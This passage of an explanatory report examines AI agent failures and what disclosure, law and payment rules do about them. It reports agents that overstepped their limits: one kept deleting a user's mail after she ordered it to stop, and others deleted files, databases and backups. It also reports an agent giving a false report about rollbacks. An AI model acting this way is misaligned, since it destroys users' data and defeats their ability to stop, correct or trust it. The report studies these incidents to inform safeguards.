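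Yue could see the agent's commands in the chat on her phone, including one labelled "Nuclear option" to trash all mail older than February 15 that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer and killed every process on it, according to her message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

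The model may have received her messages and continued, or the software may have held them until the model finished. Either way, her typed orders could stop the model only if it followed them. She could stop it regardless by killing the process, but only at her desk.

People can usually restore mail from a trash folder for a while, but the posts Willison quotes don't mention whether Yue did. The agent apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, but it made that promise in the chat, so a later compaction could remove it too.

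### A professor's lecture notes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Baude came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

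Renumbering pages doesn't normally involve deleting a syllabus, so Baude had no particular reason to expect it. He was at a restaurant and couldn't have stopped it. But he recovered everything from Dropbox, a storage service that keeps earlier versions of files and that Claude couldn't alter.

The agent accurately reported the loss, writing that it had deleted the files "through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. But "carelessness" doesn't identify a cause. Cross notes that nobody has disclosed which model Baude used or how it reached his files, so the agent might have misread the request, used a faulty tool or had wider permissions than Baude intended.

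In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, as Antipov (2026) describes in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent accurately reported what it had done, but backups restored only part of the data.

### Faster than the user can react

Suppose an agent is doing damage at a steady rate. The damage done by the time the user stops it is:

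damage = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

A developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files, and one who took a minute would have lost about 28,000. The figures are a useful illustration but poor evidence, because they come from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

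A user can't limit the damage by reacting quickly when a single action does all of it. The founder of PocketOS, a software company, wrote that a coding agent had deleted its live database and the backups stored with it in a single request that took nine seconds (lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). A log could have shown him the request only after the agent sent it. The company lost an estimated three months of data, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*.

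Knight's staff had forty-five minutes, long enough to disconnect a computer, but they spent the time looking for the cause. The router was making about 1,500 trades a second. If the total loss had built up evenly, each minute of investigation would have cost around $10 million. With an agent this fast, it can be better to stop it before looking for the cause, which requires a working switch and someone with the authority to use it.

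When nobody can react in time, protection has to be in place before the agent acts. Software can refuse an action, ask for approval, or delay the action's effect. For example, a trash folder that keeps deleted mail for 30 days gives the user that long, instead of a few seconds, to notice a mistake.

### Would more transparency have helped?

These failures had several causes, and some cases had more than one:

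| Cause | Example | Would more transparency have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the wrong rule | Old code on Knight's eighth server | Probably, if someone had compared the servers or read the emails |
| The agent lost an instruction or didn't follow it | Yue's request to wait; Lemkin's freeze | Possibly, if the users had known beforehand how weak the instruction was |
| The agent gave a false report | Replit's agent on rollbacks | It would have corrected Lemkin's belief but not prevented the deletion |
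| The agent acted faster than the user could | PocketOS | No, if it only showed the action as it happened |

Knight's case is a strong argument for transparency. The SEC concluded that either a second check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the failure. But staff already had access to the emails, and more information of the same sort would probably have gone unread too. They needed a message that stood out and told them what to do.

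Lemkin needed to know that nothing enforced the freeze and that the agent had access to the live database. Neither fact is about how the model makes decisions, so a full account of its reasoning might not have included them. Yue might have benefited from a warning that compaction was about to shorten her instructions, or from a display of the ones still in effect. Nobody has shown that users would notice such a display, and Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone even when she could see every command.

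Enforced limits would have prevented more of the harm. With read-only access to Yue's mail, OpenClaw could have suggested deletions without making any. A separate database would have protected Lemkin's records, and a limit that actually blocked orders would have reduced Knight's losses. In early 2026, Claude Code deleted a developer's live database and its snapshots, and Ferreira similarly criticises the wide permissions the developer had given it. Limits do make agents less convenient, since Yue would have had to grant OpenClaw more access before it could make the deletions she approved. They might not have saved Baude's files, because his agent needed permission to change files, and on many systems that includes permission to delete them.

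### Rates, human mistakes and unpublished failures

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Like any count of failures, it doesn't show how often agents fail. Tests can measure a failure rate, but only for the tasks the testers chose. In one experiment that SmarterArticles describes, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs.

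Case reports also can't show whether a human assistant would have done better. People made several of the mistakes at Knight, including missing a server and removing code that worked. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same jobs with the same permissions, and count how often each caused harm and how much of it they could reverse.

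The published cases are probably not typical. Lemkin was already posting about his project, and an alignment director losing control of her email is newsworthy. A company that loses customers' data to an agent has reasons not to disclose it, and some users may never notice that a file is missing. Near misses are even less likely to be reported, although they would show which safeguards work.

Several reports of one failure may all rely on the same person's account. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) contains a news article based on Lemkin's claims, so it adds little independent confirmation. Summaries can also introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data.

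The Knight case is much better documented than the three language-model cases because the SEC investigated it and published findings on the code, the emails and the failed fix. The SEC was looking for breaches of a rule on risk controls, so its order concentrates on the controls Knight lacked, but it also traces the failure to one server and a change made seven years earlier. The accounts of the three language-model cases come mostly from the users, who could describe what they asked for and what they lost but had to infer much of what happened in between.

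## What developers disclose and what the law requires

Lemkin, Yue and Baude might have been more careful if they had known how their agents could fail. Before people delegate a task, they depend largely on what the agent's developer has published. Afterwards, they depend on the records companies keep and on rules about who is liable for a mistake.

### Thirty agents and their documents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a project led from the University of Cambridge, examined what the public could find out about 30 agents as of December 31, 2025. They used language models to search for candidates, which produced a list of 95, and kept those that met three conditions:

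- **Agency.** The agent can do most of a task by itself, work towards a broad goal in several steps, change things outside the chat and adapt to new tasks.
- **Impact.** Many people search for it, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to a recognised group of leading AI companies.
- **Practicality.** Anyone can get it, it needs no software engineering, and it handles general tasks.

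Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications, five operate a browser and 13 automate office work. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, and a second person checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four developers made substantive comments.

| What a user might look for | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| A safety and evaluation document about the agent itself | 4 of 30 agents have one |
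| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 disclose none |
| Tests by outsiders | No information for 23 of 30 |
| A detailed record of actions with the agent's reasoning | 10 of 30 provide one |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 document one |

The four agents with their own safety documents, called system cards, are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers may publish tests of the underlying language model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a test of the model alone might not reveal the kind of lost instruction Yue suspected.

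Even a thorough system card is of limited use for predicting what an agent will do. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent covers risks the company tested, such as false statements, attempts to get around the agent's safeguards and help with cyberattacks. Users can't predict from it how the agent will make an everyday choice, such as which hotel to book.

### What a missing document shows

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. Some developers of the 25 agents may therefore have run safety tests but kept the results private or shown them only to business customers. The researchers also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages.

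If the researchers couldn't find a document, that is still good evidence that users won't find it either, because the researchers probably searched much harder than someone choosing an agent would.

The documents that exist may not be accurate. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so some of the 20 that have a documented way for users to stop them may have a stop button that works too slowly to help.

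The index can't show whether disclosure is improving, because its predecessor used different criteria to choose agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. Many of the 30 agents in the newer index have probably changed since the end of 2025.

### Whose interests the agent serves

A safety test doesn't show whether a company earns money from an agent's choices. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses Amazon as an example. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made the agent part of Alexa for Shopping, which recommends products using a person's shopping history, preferences and audio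 data.

Amazon benefits if people stay in its app and choose its advertisers' products, and if it collects data on what they buy from competitors. It doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. The brief shows that Amazon has an incentive to steer shoppers, but not that it does so.

A user could watch every step an agent takes and still miss a conflict of interest. Suppose a booking agent accurately shows the user that it searched for hotels, opened five pages, compared the prices and booked the third hotel because of its location. If the agent's provider earns a commission from that hotel and its search tool lists partners first, the user would need to see the contract and the ranking method to know why the hotel was among the five.

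Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies to disclose such arrangements, but they think disclosure isn't enough. It works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. They propose four duties for the companies that develop and deploy agents:

1. Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
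3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

The duties would fall on the companies behind the agents because software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose a duty of loyalty under existing agency law, since users don't directly control those companies. They want Congress to create that duty, starting with fields such as health care and finance.

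### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a US Senate bill that has not become law, contains a version of this duty. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on July 21, 2026, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

The bill would let people use a "custodial user agent" on large online platforms. The discussion draft from June, Warner (2026), in *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, defines this as software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A large platform is one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Under the draft, the agent must:

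- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, except any that the user has told it to delete
- not benefit itself at the user's expense
- not act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations"
- take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take

Providers could not use their terms of service to escape these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill as introduced would also impose duties that users can't waive, including keeping real-time records that others can audit. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which could remove providers that broke the rules.

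The bill's phrase "reasonable expectations" would give predictability some legal weight, but it could be hard to apply. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than they expected. The bill doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider should bear the loss.

The records might not help a user who suspects a conflict of interest. A record of actions would show the booking, but not necessarily the hotels the agent rejected or the commission its provider earned. The draft's definition also covers only dealings with large platforms, so it would exclude an agent that only edits files on its user's computer.

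### European rules

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement is more useful to a shopkeeper who receives a message from an agent than to the user who sent the agent and already knows it is AI.

The act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended use in specific contexts. They argue that this leaves out some harms an agent could cause, such as favouring products that earn its operator a commission.

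The European Law Institute, an independent association of lawyers and scholars, has published model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. The rules cover questions such as when an assistant's actions count as the consumer's own. They have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Payment companies have moved faster than legislators. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for payments by agents to April 18, 2026. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, confirms that Visa's published rules now explicitly cover these payments, while Mastercard's don't mention them.

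Visa's rule makes cardholders responsible for what an agent's payment provider does "as if the Cardholder initiated the Transaction", as quoted by the software vendor TinyFish. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* reports that the rules also require defined payment instructions, an identity check, the cardholder's acknowledgement of responsibility, and order confirmations that companies keep for 120 days. Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a public dispute category for mistakes by agents.

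Shneiderman wanted users to accept responsibility for what their computers did, and Visa's rule makes them responsible for a purchase whether or not they could have foreseen it.

US law may not protect users when an agent buys the wrong thing. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and other electronic transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone else without actual authority from the consumer. FBT Gibbons imagines a user asking an agent to buy a replacement filter and the agent buying the wrong one at double the price. Because the user gave the agent access to the payment account, the purchase may count as authorised. Some agents can also pay in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) through systems that give consumers no right to reverse a payment.

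Users may also struggle to prove that an agent disobeyed them. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. Each record is accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted the order because the user gave the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

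Luitel proposes turning the instruction into a signed limit, in this case "no purchase", which the user approves before the agent starts. Every request would include a reference number for the task, and the retailer would check the limit before taking payment. This would prevent the purchase as well as document the attempt. The AI AGENT Act wouldn't expressly require such a chain of evidence. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides parts of it, including a record of the limits the user approved, but doesn't specify who bears a loss.

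### Identifiers and activity logs

Researchers had proposed some of these measures two years earlier. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, described three:

- **Agent identifiers** tell a website, bank or other party that it is dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. An attached "agent card" could name the user and developer, and list the agent's permissions and test results.
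- **Real-time monitoring** flags or blocks problematic actions as they happen.
- **Activity logs** record what goes into and comes out of an agent, so that investigators can later trace the cause of harm.

Chan and colleagues suggested collecting more detail where the risks were greater. They called for more research into the measures and their drawbacks and did not urge immediate adoption.

Companies have since adopted identifiers piecemeal. In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps merchants tell approved agents from malicious bots. For seven of the 30 agents in the index, developers had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise the agent. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so websites could verify where they came from.

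Official standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft paper in February 2026 on how agents could prove their identity and authority. According to Luitel, the paper starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumers' agents for possible later work. The AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to find or develop standards for consumers' agents, but Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the Act's June draft wouldn't require providers to use them.

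Some developers have a reason to avoid identifiers. Six of the 30 agents imitated ordinary browser traffic. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that websites often block agents or give them worse service, sometimes secretly, so an agent that identifies itself may be less useful to its user. The paper proposes that agents declare their purpose and whom they act for, and that websites disclose how they treat agents. Without that disclosure from websites, a user can't tell whether an agent missed a cheaper ticket or the website never showed it one.

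### Cost, privacy and unread records

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs cost more to keep and take expertise to analyse. Rules about them could especially burden people who run their own agents. Warner's June draft counts such a person as a provider, so someone using OpenClaw on a large platform through the bill's system would have to register with the FTC. The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own declaration that it complies, which would reduce the work but also make registration weaker evidence that an agent is safe.

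Privacy is a more serious objection. The log of an agent that shops, books medical appointments and moves money reveals much of its user's private life. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. They suggest limiting how much detail each party can see and requiring a compelling reason before anyone can identify a user.

Deleting records protects privacy but can destroy evidence. A user who told an agent to delete its history could not later prove that they had told it not to buy the shirt. One compromise would be to keep the instruction and the payment record until the deadline for disputes has passed, and delete the rest sooner.

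The third objection is that few people will read the records. Users already skip much of what agents show them, and a legal right to see more won't give them more time to read it. But records can be useful even if users rarely open them. A bank can consult them in a dispute, and software can check a signed spending limit before every payment. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute because they leave out most of what the agents did.

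Records that users have to request are least useful against hidden commissions, because people who don't suspect a problem won't ask. One booking proves little, since the hotel that paid a commission may have been the best choice. A regulator could compare thousands of bookings to see whether an agent favours hotels that pay it commissions over similar hotels at the same price. The logs would have to include the options the agent rejected, and the regulator would need access to many users' records, which would make the privacy problem worse.
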